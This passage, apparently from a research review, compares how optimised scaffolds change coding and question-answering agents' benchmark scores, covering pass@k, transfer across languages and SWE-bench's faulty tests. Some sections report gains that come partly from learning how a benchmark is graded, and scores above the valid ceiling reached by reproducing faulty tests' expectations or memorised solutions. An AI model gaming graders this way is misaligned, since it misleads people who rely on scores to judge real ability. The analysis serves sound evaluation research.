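where p is the share of tasks that the old scaffold solves, r is the share of its failures that the new one turns into successes, and q is the share of its successes that the new one breaks. As p rises, there are fewer failures left to repair and more successes to lose.

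In their results on DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 long programming tasks, the old scaffold succeeded in 248 of 339 attempts with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and mini-SWE-agent. The new one recovered 44 of the 91 failures (r = 48%) and lost 33 of the successes (q = 13%), for a net gain of 3.2 percentage points. With the same r and q, an agent that started with a 50% success rate would gain 17.5 points, and one that started at 90% would lose 7.1. Both r and q would change with the model and the tasks, and some of the recoveries and losses are chance differences between runs. Still, the formula helps explain why edits that help a weak agent can harm a strong one.

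To keep q low, Xia and colleagues prevent the search from rewriting the whole scaffold. Their method compares a successful and a failed attempt at the same task and turns the difference into a rule, which consists of a trigger and guidance for the agent. For example, after a test that the agent wrote itself has passed, one rule prompts the agent to check whether the test covers everything the task requires.

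Each rule then has to pass several checks:

- A reviewing model compares the rule with the two attempts and can narrow it. One rule told the agent to run the existing tests and fix any failures. The reviewer changed it to cover only failures that the agent's own edits had caused.
- A program replays recorded attempts at other tasks to see when the rule would fire. It rejects rules that fire almost regardless of whether an attempt succeeded, and rules that single out successes more often than failures.
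- Another model checks that the evidence supports the diagnosis, that the rule does not give away the solution to its source task, and that it asks for a correction only when a check has failed or the task requires it.

The rules came from 300 attempts at 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. Xia and colleagues froze the rules and tested them on DeepSWE, which shares no code repositories with the source tasks, and on Terminal-Bench 2.1. They used three models, each with a light scaffold and with its developer's own scaffold. All 12 scores rose, by 1.1 to 7.9 points and by an average of 3.5.

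None of these gains is conclusive by itself. The paper gives 95% ranges for four full-benchmark results with DeepSeek, and all four include zero. The 3.2-point gain on DeepSWE, for instance, has a range from −2.4 to 8.8. The stronger evidence is that all 12 results are positive. If the rules did nothing and the comparisons were independent, that would happen about once in 4,000 tries. The comparisons share tasks and models, so the true odds are less extreme, but a small general benefit is the most likely explanation.

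That result is better than AHE's on SWE-bench Verified, and the test was demanding because the source and target tasks differ in both projects and type of work. How much of the original gain carried over is unknown, because Xia and colleagues chose the rules by replaying old logs and did not score the new mini-SWE-agent scaffold on its source tasks. They also generated new rules for every pairing of model and scaffold. As with Harness², the procedure worked with several models, but no finished scaffold was moved from one model to another. They also did not compare the rules with simply making several attempts at each task.

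Xia and colleagues compared their method with three other searches, using the same model, starting scaffold and recorded attempts. Two of the others gained 0.3 points on DeepSWE. The third, Meta-Harness, gained 2.0 points on its source tasks but lost 4.1 on DeepSWE. This looks like overfitting, and it shows that a gain on the source tasks can turn into a loss elsewhere. But it is a poor measure of what a full Meta-Harness search would achieve, because Xia and colleagues tested only one Meta-Harness candidate on the source tasks, whereas Lee and colleagues typically tested about 60.

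The number of source tasks also seems to matter. With rules from 25 or 50 tasks, the agent scored 3.2 and 2.4 points lower on DeepSWE than with no rules. With 75 tasks it gained 1.2 points, and with 100 it gained 3.2. The smaller sets went through a slightly different selection procedure, so the trend may not be due to size alone. If the trend holds for other methods, the 45 search tasks in the experiment by Wang and colleagues were probably too few.

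Another experiment kept the rules' triggers and topics but replaced the prompts to re-examine the work with specific corrections. The agent's DeepSWE score fell from 76.4% to 65.5%, below the 73.2% it had reached with no rules. The corrections came from the same source tasks as the successful rules, so the difference is that the corrections carried over more of the old solutions. An instruction about what to change may be wrong in an unfamiliar project, where a reminder to look for untested requirements still makes sense.

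## What an optimised scaffold changes in a model's performance

Transfer experiments measure how much of a gain persists in a new setting, but not what the scaffold changed. An agent's average score can rise because it succeeds more often on tasks it could already sometimes solve, or because it solves tasks it had not solved before. Researchers call the first elicitation and the second expansion. If scaffolds mainly uncover abilities a model already has, most gains should be elicitation. The distinction also matters to developers who train models on successful runs, since only expansion gives them solutions to new tasks.

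### Pass@k and the two kinds of gain

To tell elicitation from expansion, researchers give each agent many attempts at every task and compare pass@k for small and large k. The usual formula comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. They run n attempts at each task, where n is at least k, and count the successes, c:

pass@k = average over tasks of [1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)]

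C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, so the fraction is the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n all failed. Suppose an agent succeeds in 2 of 10 attempts at a task. There are 252 ways to pick five of the ten attempts, and 56 of them contain only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 78%. The simpler formula, 1 − (1 − 0.2)^5, gives 67%, and Chen and colleagues show that it is biased.

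The invented example below has 100 tasks and three new scaffolds that all raise pass@1 from 18% to 48%.

| Scaffold | Chance of success per attempt | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass@64 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | 30% on 60 tasks, 0% on the rest | 18% | 50% | 60% |
| A | 80% on the same 60 tasks | 48% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 30% on the same 60 tasks, 75% on the other 40 | 48% | 90% | 100% |
| C | 96% on 50 of the 60 tasks | 48% | 50% | 50% |

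Scaffold A only draws out abilities the model already has, and the plain scaffold catches up with it when both get enough attempts. Scaffold B lets the agent solve 40 more tasks, so its lead grows from 30 to 40 points as attempts increase. Scaffold C makes the agent more reliable on fewer tasks, and it ends up scoring below the plain scaffold when both get many attempts.

This test became popular in a debate about reinforcement learning. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after training on problems with automatically checked answers. The trained models did better with one attempt (pass@1), but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of maths problems, an original 32-billion-parameter model led its trained version by about 9 points with 128 attempts.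 *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Yan and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite for agents trained to use tools, whose lead over the original grew with the number of attempts. A scaffold also controls which tools and information a model gets, so its gains could follow either pattern.

### A small model that beats a large one on the first attempt

In *Elicitation or Expansion?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026) applied the test to scaffolds. They optimised scaffolds with Meta-Harness, using Claude Opus 5 as the editor, then compared each result with its starting scaffold and with a stronger model running in that starting scaffold.

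Kim and colleagues used LawBench as one of their datasets. In it, the model reads about a criminal case and predicts the charges. The starting scaffold fills the prompt with labelled examples. The optimised one builds a memory from the same pool of examples and retrieves what seems relevant to each case. They ran every system 64 times on 100 cases.

| System | pass@1 | pass@64 |
| --- | --- | --- |
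| GPT-OSS-20B, starting scaffold | 18.9% | 53% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, optimised scaffold | 44.0% | 56% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, starting scaffold | 28.0% | 60% |

With one attempt, the small model in the optimised scaffold beats the much larger model by 16.05 points. The larger model moves ahead at 11 attempts and leads by 4 points at 64 attempts.

Most of the gain is elicitation, meaning that the small model solves more reliably the cases it could already solve. In the starting scaffold, it solved 53 cases at least once. In the optimised one, it solved 49 of these and seven new ones. The 49 shared cases account for 21.0 of the 25.1 points gained at pass@1, or 84%. The net increase of three cases could easily be chance. When Kim and colleagues prepared the memory once and reused it for every attempt, the model solved 53% of cases at least once, the same as in the starting scaffold. They also optimised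 a scaffold for the larger model, which raised its pass@1 from 28.0% to 38.7% while its pass@64 fell from 60% to 59%.

Elicitation can still help users a lot. With eight attempts in the starting scaffold, the small model solved 42.2% of the cases, fewer than the optimised scaffold solved in one attempt. A user who receives eight different answers also has to work out which is right, whereas pass@k assumes a perfect judge. Chen and colleagues measured how much that assumption matters for an early OpenAI coding model. With 100 attempts per problem, the model solved 77.5% of HumanEval when tests selected the answer, but 44.5% when the selected answer was the one it had given the highest average probability.

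### Hard questions and the George Litto search

Kim and colleagues also optimised scaffolds for HotpotQA, whose questions require evidence from more than one passage. On easy questions, Qwen3-8B in the optimised scaffolds matched or beat Qwen3-32B in the starting one. On hard questions, Qwen3-8B succeeded more often in the optimised scaffolds, but the share of questions it solved at least once in 128 attempts barely changed. That share was 70.7% in the starting scaffold and 70.7% or 73.2% in the optimised ones, compared with 78.0% for Qwen3-32B.

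These percentages are consistent with a set of 41 hard questions, so optimisation added at most one solved question, and the larger model leads by only two or three. A gap that small is weak evidence of a general limit. But all 40 scaffolds from one search stayed below the larger model on hard questions, whatever the number of attempts. Kim and colleagues then repeated the search with more hard questions included. Pass@1 on the hard test questions rose from 56.9% to 59.3%, almost equal to the larger model's 59.5%, but coverage stayed at 73.2%.

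Reinforcement learning has trouble with questions that the model never solves, because they produce no reward to learn from. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that some outside structure has to come first. Scaffold search does not face quite the same obstacle, because the editor in Meta-Harness can read the logs of failed attempts, but it still added almost no coverage here.

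Coverage grew more on AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated phone and web applications. At medium reasoning effort, GPT-OSS-120B solved 82.5% of the hard tasks within 128 attempts in the starting scaffold, and 88.9% or 92.1% depending on which optimised scaffold it used. At high effort, the same model reached 92.1% without optimisation, so raising the reasoning effort increased coverage at least as much as optimising the scaffold did.

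One HotpotQA question shows how a scaffold can add coverage. The question depends on who produced the film *Blow Out*, and the evidence is in an abstract about George Litto. In the starting scaffold, the second search restated the question. It never retrieved the abstract in 128 attempts, and the model answered that the passages did not mention the producer. The optimised scaffold searched for the intermediate name found in the first round. It retrieved the abstract in 125 of 128 attempts, and the model answered correctly in 122.

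This counts as expansion under the pass@k test. But the model could presumably have answered all along if the scaffold had supplied the abstract. An expansion in what an agent solves therefore doesn't prove that the scaffold gave the model a new ability.

### The same scaffold on three new text datasets

Kim and colleagues optimised the LawBench scaffold jointly on two other text datasets, then applied it unchanged to FiNER (labelling numbers in financial reports), GoEmotions (naming the emotion in a comment) and Banking77 (sorting bank customers' requests). Both scaffolds received labelled examples from the new datasets.

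| Dataset | Starting scaffold, pass@8 | Optimised scaffold, pass@8 | Difference at pass@8 | Difference at pass@64 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FiNER | 82.4% | 79.2% | −3.3 | −6.0 |
| GoEmotions | 61.1% | 55.9% | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| Banking77 | 91.1% | 80.1% | −11.0 | −11.3 |

At pass@1 the optimised scaffold was slightly ahead on FiNER and GoEmotions, but it had lost both leads by the second attempt.

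The scaffold's code explains at least part of the Banking77 loss. It chooses a prompt based on the number of labels and their average length. When there are at least 30 fairly short labels, it uses a prompt that lets the model return several of them, separated by semicolons. This suits LawBench, where one case can involve several charges. Banking77 also has many short labels, so it gets the same prompt, even though each request has exactly one correct label.

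In one Banking77 example, a customer wrote, "I need a new card and I live in the United States." The correct label was "country_support". The model returned "order_physical_card; country_support", which counts as wrong even though it includes the correct label. Further attempts help little, because the scaffold picks the same kind of prompt each time. Its coverage of Banking77 rose only from 79.3% with four attempts to 80.1% with eight.

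The faulty rule mentions no crimes, charges or court cases, so a search for text copied from LawBench would not find it. Someone would have to notice that a rule about label length depends on an unstated assumption about the task.

Answer format can also distort scores in the other direction. HotpotQA's usual scoring requires an exact match, so Qwen3-32B, which often replied in full sentences, scored below Qwen3-8B. A scaffold that only shortened Qwen3-32B's replies would have appeared to make it better at answering questions. Kim and colleagues avoided this by also accepting longer replies that contained the correct answer.

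### What a finite number of attempts cannot prove

Guessing makes the pass@64 results on the new datasets hard to interpret. The guessing rates that Kim and colleagues report imply that FiNER has 12 possible labels. Random guessing would find the right label at least once in 64 attempts 99.6% of the time on FiNER, about 90% on GoEmotions and 57% on Banking77. A scaffold can therefore lose coverage because its wrong answers vary less. Guessing matters less at pass@8, where the optimised scaffold was also behind on all three datasets. The Banking77 loss looks reliable, but the other two are less certain.

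Coverage also depends on how much the attempts differ. On the text datasets, Kim and colleagues set the models to produce their most likely output, so most of the variety came from the prompts. The starting scaffold drew new examples for every query, whereas the optimised one rebuilt its memory for each repetition. Some of the starting scaffold's improvement with more attempts may come from its more varied prompts.

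A long run of failures also doesn't prove that an agent can't do a task. Chen and colleagues describe a HumanEval problem that their model solved in 0.5% of attempts. An agent with that chance of success would fail 128 times in a row about 53% of the time. If an agent fails all n attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as roughly 3/n at 95% confidence, or 2.3% for 128 attempts. The starting scaffold's real chance of success on the George Litto question could therefore be 1% or 2%, though the rise to 95% would still be very large.

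Using a larger k doesn't solve the problem, because even random text would eventually contain a correct solution if k were astronomically large, as Yue and colleagues point out. A task can count as expansion with 64 attempts and as elicitation with 1,000, so the distinction is meaningful only for a stated number of attempts. Right answers can also come from wrong reasoning, but when Yue and colleagues read the original model's solutions to the 25 hardest maths problems it had solved in one benchmark, they found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. Lucky successes are much less likely on coding tasks than on maths problems, because the code must pass a full set of tests.

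### Avoidable errors in eight programming languages

Researchers can also find out what a scaffold changed by examining the failures it turned into successes. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026; not the group that made SWE-agent) did this in *One Recipe, Many Harnesses* for bug-fixing tasks in eight programming languages. They ran a search method based on AHE separately for each combination of language and model, using 20 tasks for the search and 50 held-out tasks for the final test. In each search, the same model attempted the tasks and edited the scaffold. The table shows average scores on the held-out tasks across the eight languages.

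| Model | Bare scaffold | mini-SWE-agent | Evolved scaffold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.4% | 56.5% | 74.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 36.3% | 52.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 33.5% | 36.1% | 34.8% |

The size of the gain depends heavily on the baseline. Haiku gained 48 points over the bare scaffold but 18 over mini-SWE-agent, while DeepSeek gained 19 points over the bare scaffold and 3 over mini-SWE-agent. GPT-5-mini gained almost nothing, and none of the three models improved on Python.

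Yang and colleagues attribute most of the gains to what they call recoverable execution defects. These are mistakes at a step the agent could already carry out correctly, which a rule written in advance can prevent. They found three common ones:

- The agent edits a test file. The benchmark later applies its own hidden changes to the same file, the two sets of changes conflict, and a correct fix scores zero.
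- The agent submits code that does not compile.
- The agent submits its work without running the test that the fix is supposed to pass.

The evolved scaffolds solved 256 held-out tasks more often than the bare one did. On 81% of these tasks, the bare scaffold submitted a patch that touched test files, and on another 7% its patch stopped the tests from building. On the remaining 12%, its patch had neither problem.

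In the search for C++ with Haiku, the bare scaffold solved 10% of the tasks. Of its 18 failures, 16 involved edited test files, and the model that read the logs judged that the fixes themselves matched the official ones. The editor added a rule against changing test files, and the score rose to 62.5%. It then added code that reminds the agent to run a test if it is about to submit without having run one, which raised the score to 72.5%. On the held-out C++ tasks, the finished scaffold solved 87.1%, compared with 12.9% for the bare one and 61.9% for mini-SWE-agent.

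The same explanation fits the cases with no gain. The three models rarely made these mistakes in Python. GPT-5-mini made few of them in any language, and it mostly failed because it could not find the faulty code or write a correct fix. It was also the weakest of the three in mini-SWE-agent, so a model that makes few of these mistakes is not necessarily strong.

A further experiment suggests that the search is better at adding familiar good practice than at discovering new facts. Yang and colleagues changed the environment so that tests failed with an error message naming an unusual remedy. The search never recorded the remedy and instead produced its usual advice about checking work. Held-out scores fell slightly.

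### Moving a scaffold between languages

Using DeepSeek, Yang and colleagues also ran scaffolds evolved for one language unchanged on another. Across the 20 ordered pairs of five languages, the transferred scaffold beat the bare one in 18 pairs but fell short of one evolved for the target language in 14. On average, it provided 63% of the gain from the target language's own scaffold.

The worst result came from moving the JavaScript scaffold to TypeScript, where the ratio was −2.30. TypeScript's own scaffold gained 19.2 points over a bare score of 44.2%, so the JavaScript scaffold lost about 44 points, leaving a final score near zero. Yang and colleagues explain that the JavaScript scaffold tells the agent to run tests but not to check that the code compiles, and that TypeScript's test tools often skip the type checks that the benchmark performs. But the bare scaffold doesn't tell the agent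 to check that the code compiles either, and the agent still solved 44.2% of the tasks with it, so something else in the JavaScript scaffold must have done harm.

In another test, a model condensed the lessons from all the languages into ten general guidelines that named no commands or file paths. This single scaffold recovered 68% of the gain on Java, 65% on C++ and 48% on TypeScript. On Go and JavaScript it did slightly better than the languages' own scaffolds, recovering 108% and 113% of the gain. Those two percentages are imprecise because the gains were only 15 and 20 points, each with a standard error of about 8.

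General advice evidently accounts for much of the improvement, and the rest depends on details such as the right build command. But two of the ten guidelines are about avoiding conflicts with the benchmark's hidden test changes. All eight sets of tasks use that grading method, so results across languages cannot show how much of the advice would help on tasks graded differently.

### Which models can use an improved scaffold

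A scaffold can contain good advice that a particular model does not follow. In *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026; not the group behind AHE) separated the model that edits the scaffold from the model that uses it. The edits mainly added skills, which are written procedures the agent can load when needed. They scored each task before the editor saw its log, so the log could not influence that task's score.

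The choice of editor made little difference. On every benchmark, the average gains from the best and worst of seven editors differed by at most 3.1 points, even though the editors ranged from the small Qwen3.5-9B to Claude Opus 4.6. Yang and colleagues found a similarly small difference on Go tasks, where scaffolds produced by a 20-billion-parameter editor scored 34.2% and those produced by Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 35.6%.

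The model using the scaffold mattered much more. The gains below are averages over three editors on SWE-bench Verified. The last two columns come from SkillsBench, a benchmark of 86 varied tasks. They show how often the agent loaded a skill and how often it then followed that skill, according to a judging model.

| Model | Starting score | Average gain | Loaded a skill | Followed a loaded skill |
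| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.6% | 4.3 | 25% | 14% |
| Qwen3-235B | 20.7% | 17.9 | 96% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.2% | 12.7 | 45% | 44% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.0% | 0.3 | 79% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.2% | 2.7 | 96% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.2% | 2.4 | 96% | 76% |

Lin and colleagues report the best gain from the three editors instead of the average, which favours lucky results. Their reported gain for Haiku is 2.4 points, although two of the three editors slightly lowered its score.

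They conclude that mid-strength models benefit most. The weakest model, Qwen3-32B, often failed to use the new material at all. In one run it chose the right skill but put the request to load it inside a longer action, which the environment rejected. In another it loaded a procedure with several fallback steps but never tried them after the first step failed. A judge also scored how closely agents followed a skill during a run. Qwen3-32B's score fell from 0.52 just after loading to 0.13 at the end, compared with a drop from 0.89 to 0.80 for Opus 4.6.

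The pattern is less regular on the other benchmarks. On SkillsBench, Haiku had the largest gain, 15.1 points with the best editor, and Qwen3-235B had the smallest, 1.1 points, although their starting scores were almost the same. Gains also depend on the type of task. SWE-bench Verified contains only Python projects. In the study by Yang and colleagues, Haiku gained nothing on Python either, but it gained about 55 points on average in the other seven languages. A small gain on one benchmark is therefore poor evidence that a model no longer benefits from scaffolds.

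Lin and colleagues suggest that strong models gain little because they already solve most tasks, but that can only be part of the reason. Opus 4.6 left 25.8% of SWE-bench Verified unsolved, and even the best updated scaffold, edited by Claude Haiku 4.5, raised its score by only 3.6 percentage points.

### Latent ability and narrow gains

The elicitation results support the view that scaffolds often uncover abilities a model already has. The small model could already solve 49 of the LawBench cases that account for most of its gain, and Haiku had often written a correct C++ fix but then made the fix worthless by changing the test files.

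Pass@k does not measure latent ability directly, however, because it also depends on how consistently the old scaffold fails. If Haiku edits the test files in nearly every attempt, extra attempts will hardly help, and a rule against such edits will look like expansion even though the model could already write the fix. Yang and colleagues did not run enough attempts per task to check this. They report finding no recovered task where the scaffold enabled a repair beyond the model's ability, but they inferred this from their diagnosis of the failures and did not measure the limit of that ability.

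An elicited gain can also be very narrow. An agent that obeys the rule against editing test files will not write a new test along with a bug fix, though outside the benchmark a maintainer may well want one. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that part of their absolute gain comes from learning how the benchmark is graded. Checking that the code compiles also elicits an ability the model already has, but it is useful in almost any compiled project.

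Expansion does not predict transfer any better. Searching for an intermediate name is a sensible way to answer many two-step questions, so the change that led to George Litto could be useful well beyond HotpotQA, although Kim and colleagues did not test it elsewhere. For either kind of gain, transfer depends on whether the new setting also has the obstacle that the scaffold removed.

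## Coding scaffolds on SWE-bench and its successors

Developers have been building scaffolds for SWE-bench since 2024. Models have gone through several generations in that time, so the benchmark's history shows what happened to scaffold gains as models improved. Other groups have also published newer sets of tasks, and in a few cases researchers have run the same scaffold and model on both old and new tasks.

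### From special tools to a plain shell

Yang and colleagues designed SWE-agent's tools around GPT-4 Turbo's mistakes. They read its logs on a few development tasks, changed the tools, then tried different settings for the file viewer and the history. To find out which features mattered, they changed one at a time and ran the agent on the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite.

| Version of SWE-agent | Tasks solved | Change |
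| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 18.0% | – |
| No demonstration in the prompt | 16.3% | −1.7 |
| No syntax checker | 15.0% | −3.0 |
| All earlier outputs kept in full | 15.0% | −3.0 |
| File viewer shows 30 lines, not 100 | 14.3% | −3.7 |
| File viewer shows the whole file | 12.7% | −5.3 |

Each percentage point is only three tasks, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. The larger differences suggest weaknesses that a later model might not have. GPT-4 Turbo did worse when shown a whole file, and it often broke code while editing. On the full benchmark, 51.7% of its runs included at least one failed edit. Its chance of eventually making a successful edit fell from 90.5% at the first attempt to 57.2% after one failure.

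Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Agentless*, questioned whether the model needed an agent loop at all. Their scaffold takes every issue through the same steps:

1. The model reads the issue and a list of the project's file names, and picks suspicious files. A text search adds files whose code resembles the issue, and the scaffold keeps the top three.
2. The model sees only the headers of the classes and functions in those files and picks the relevant ones. It then reads their code and chooses where to edit. The scaffold repeats this last choice to get four sets of locations.
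3. The model writes ten patches for each set, or 40 in total.
4. The model writes tests that should reproduce the bug. The scaffold runs them on the original code and keeps the most common one that works.
5. The scaffold runs the project's existing tests and the new test on the patches, discards the worse ones and submits the most common patch among the rest.

With GPT-4o, Agentless solved 32.0% of the Lite tasks at $0.70 per issue, while SWE-agent solved 18.3% at $2.53. Agentless was cheaper even though it wrote 40 patches, probably because it never resends a growing history. But choosing among those patches is a form of test-time scaling, and SWE-agent submits the result of a single run, so the 13.7-point difference doesn't show that a fixed sequence of steps is better than a loop.

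Mini-SWE-agent has only a command line, without special tools or a fixed sequence of steps. According to *SWE-Doctor* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the agent usually tries to write a test that reproduces the bug, edits the code, reruns the test, sometimes checks other cases, and submits. Agentless goes through similar stages, but its program, rather than the model, determines what happens next.

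### Has the gap between scaffolds narrowed?

Public scores collected in a survey by Guo, Hao and colleagues seem to show that scaffolds mattered less as models improved. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-4o solved 23.2% of the tasks with SWE-agent and 38.8% with Agentless, a difference of 15.6 points. The scores for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 with three scaffolds were 73.2%, 76.8% and 77.6%, a range of 4.4 points.

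However, the second range combines scores from two models. The lowest score comes from Opus 4 and the other two from Opus 4.5. The survey has enough other scores to compare mini-SWE-agent with a richer scaffold on each of four Claude models. For three of them, the richer scaffold is a version of SWE-agent with shell and editing tools. For Opus 4.5, it is OpenHands, which also has a web browser.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Richer scaffold | Gain | Share of the gap to 100% closed |
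| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 63.2% | 10.4 | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.9% | 72.4% | 7.5 | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 67.6% | 73.2% | 5.6 | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.8% | 77.6% | 0.8 | 3% |

The gain in points shrinks steadily, but much of the early decline happened because fewer tasks were left to solve. The richer scaffold closed about a fifth of the gap to 100% for each of the first three models. Opus 4.5 is the only exception, but its row uses a different scaffold, and its mini-SWE-agent score comes from a run with extended thinking. At medium reasoning effort that score was 74.4%, which would make the gain 3.2 points. The survey states that its table is not a controlled experiment, and a change of settings can evidently matter as much as a change of scaffold.

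Scores still differed widely between scaffolds on Terminal-Bench 2.0. In the survey, 20 models on its leaderboard had results from at least three scaffolds, and the median difference between a model's best and worst scores was 13.6 points. Some developers tune their scaffolds on the benchmark's 89 tasks, so part of the difference may come from tuning to those tasks. Even so, the narrow range on SWE-bench Verified can't be assumed to hold for strong models on other benchmarks.

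### Three scaffolds on five recent models

In a cleaner comparison, Guo, Liu and colleagues ran five recent models with mini-SWE-agent, live-SWE-agent and their own scaffold, SWE-Doctor. Live-SWE-agent lets the model make its own tools while it works. The tasks were the 436 bug fixes in SWE-bench Verified and 107 Python bug fixes from SWE-bench Pro. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved with mini-SWE-agent, and how many percentage points higher or lower it scored with the other two scaffolds.

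| Model | Verified, mini | Live against mini | Doctor against mini | Pro, mini | Live against mini | Doctor against mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 76.8% | −4.3 | +0.7 | 55.1% | +2.8 | +10.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 67.4% | 0.0 | +2.6 | 44.9% | −4.7 | +10.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.6% | +0.7 | +1.9 | 45.8% | +5.6 | +14.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 75.2% | −3.0 | +2.1 | 57.9% | −5.6 | +1.0 |
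| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 75.5% | −2.8 | +2.7 | 48.6% | +6.5 | +9.3 |
| Average | 73.7% | −1.9 | +2.0 | 50.5% | +0.9 | +8.9 |

Neither of the two existing scaffolds has a consistent advantage. Mini-SWE-agent is 1.9 points ahead on Verified and 0.9 points behind on Pro, so letting models build their own tools made little difference on average. The results for these two scaffolds alone support the view that a plain shell is now enough.

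SWE-Doctor grew out of an experiment in which Guo, Liu and colleagues replaced mini-SWE-agent's own bug-reproducing step with specialised test generators. On 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks with GPT-5.4, the unchanged agent solved 74 and the three modified versions solved 71, 71 and 73.

One failure involved a bug in Django, a Python framework for building websites, that displayed Chinese characters as escape codes on both editable and read-only admin pages. The generated test covered only the editable pages. The agent fixed those and, after the test passed, submitted a patch that left the read-only pages broken.

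SWE-Doctor instead lists every behaviour requested in the issue and writes a test for each. It runs the tests in a debugger, records where and how the code fails, and gives these notes to an unmodified mini-SWE-agent. The agent must also check its patch against the full list before submitting.

SWE-Doctor's design came from work on SWE-bench Verified, but its average gain over mini-SWE-agent was larger on SWE-bench Pro, at 8.9 points compared with 2.0 on Verified. Its average score still fell from 75.7% on Verified to 59.4% on Pro. A large drop in score on a harder benchmark is therefore not evidence that a scaffold's gain has failed to transfer.

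Extra computation is also less likely to explain the gains on Pro, because SWE-Doctor cost only 23% more per issue than mini-SWE-agent there, compared with 87% more on Verified. The main weaknesses of this evidence are that SWE-Doctor's developers tested their own scaffold and that the Pro set is small. DeepSeek's one-point gain on Pro, for example, is a single task. The two sets also share a format and a programming language, so the result is weak evidence about other kinds of work.

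### Faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified

SWE-Doctor may have gained so little on SWE-bench Verified because many of the remaining tasks are faulty. In 2024, Xia and colleagues found similar faults in SWE-bench Lite. Of its issue descriptions, 10.0% lacked information needed to solve the task, 5.0% suggested a misleading solution, and 4.3% contained the exact fix. OpenAI then released SWE-bench Verified to screen out such tasks.

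In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of that benchmark too, which The Decoder covered in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. OpenAI examined 138 tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, and concluded that the scores no longer measured coding ability well.

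At least 82 tasks, about 16% of the benchmark, are faulty, so correct work can reliably score at most about 84%. An agent can score higher only if it produces what a faulty test expects, by chance or from memory. According to the survey by Guo, Hao and colleagues, GPT-5.5 already solves 82.6% with mini-SWE-agent, so the benchmark could hardly measure the benefit of a better scaffold for that model.

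The same correction changes how SWE-Doctor's gains on Verified and Pro compare. If 16% of its 436 Verified tasks are faulty, mini-SWE-agent's average of 73.7% left about 10 points to gain, and SWE-Doctor gained a fifth of them. On Pro, it closed 18% of the gap to 100%. By this rough measure, the scaffold was about equally useful on both benchmarks. Even with the correction, AHE's scaffold gained only 0.4 of the perhaps 8 points available on SWE-bench Verified.

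SWE-bench Pro has also had faults, so CAIS repaired it before comparing Terminus-2 with Codex. Such repairs, as well as the scaffold, can affect a gap of a few points on Pro, like the one between Claude Code and neutral scaffolds.

### The same agent on old and new issues

Newer benchmarks are designed to avoid problems that models may have seen in training. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) introduces SWE-bench-Live, built from 1,319 issues that users had opened since January 2024 in 93 Python projects. An agent sets up each project automatically, so new issues can be added every month. SWE-rebench collects tasks in a similar way, according to *Live-SWE-agent* (2025), whereas SWE-bench Pro is designed to include more complex problems, like those companies face.

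Zhang and colleagues ran OpenHands with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on two benchmarks, using the same settings. It solved 43.2% of SWE-bench Verified and 19.25% of the newer SWE-bench-Live. They suspect overfitting to SWE-bench, but the 24-point drop could have at least three causes: a scaffold fitted to the old tasks, memorised solutions, or harder new tasks.

If OpenHands depended on details of the original SWE-bench projects, it should do much worse on other projects. SWE-bench-Live includes 216 new issues from eight of the original projects. OpenHands solved about 23% of these, compared with 19% of the issues from other projects. The difference has a standard error of about 3 points, so it could be chance. Even if it is real, it is small compared with the agent's 20-point drop from SWE-bench Verified to new issues in the original projects.

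The old projects are not a perfect match, however, because Django accounts for 46% of SWE-bench Verified but none of the 216 issues. SWE-bench-Live also uses the same format as SWE-bench, so a scaffold fitted to that format would keep its advantage on the new tasks, and this comparison would not show that the scaffold was fitted to the format.

Memorisation is harder to assess. Older issues and their fixes have had more time to end up in training data, yet the agent's success rate showed no clear trend between early 2024 and early 2025. Yang and colleagues also found no link between an issue's age and SWE-agent's success. But these checks only test whether age matters in general. SWE-bench's own tasks are more likely than ordinary issues to be in training data because so many people have copied and discussed them, and OpenAI's audit confirms that models have seen some of them.

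On SWE-bench-Live, the agent did worse on issues that needed larger fixes. It solved 48% of the issues whose official fix changed fewer than five lines in one file, under 10% when the fix involved at least three files or more than 100 lines, and none when it involved seven or more files. Half of the official fixes change at least 24 lines. SWE-bench-Live also probably contains more issues that nobody could solve from the description alone, because an automatic process selected its tasks, while human reviewers removed unclear tasks from SWE-bench Verified.

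Memorisation and difficulty probably explain most of the drop, but the published results don't show how much each contributes. A good start would be to compare old and new issues from the same project whose official fixes are similar in size.

A drop in one scaffold's score also doesn't show whether it kept its advantage over another scaffold. Zhang and colleagues' other experiment is more useful for that. They ran three scaffolds with four models on 300 of the new tasks.

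| Model | SWE-agent | OpenHands | Agentless |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 10.0% | 7.0% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 16.3% | 11.3% | 12.0% |
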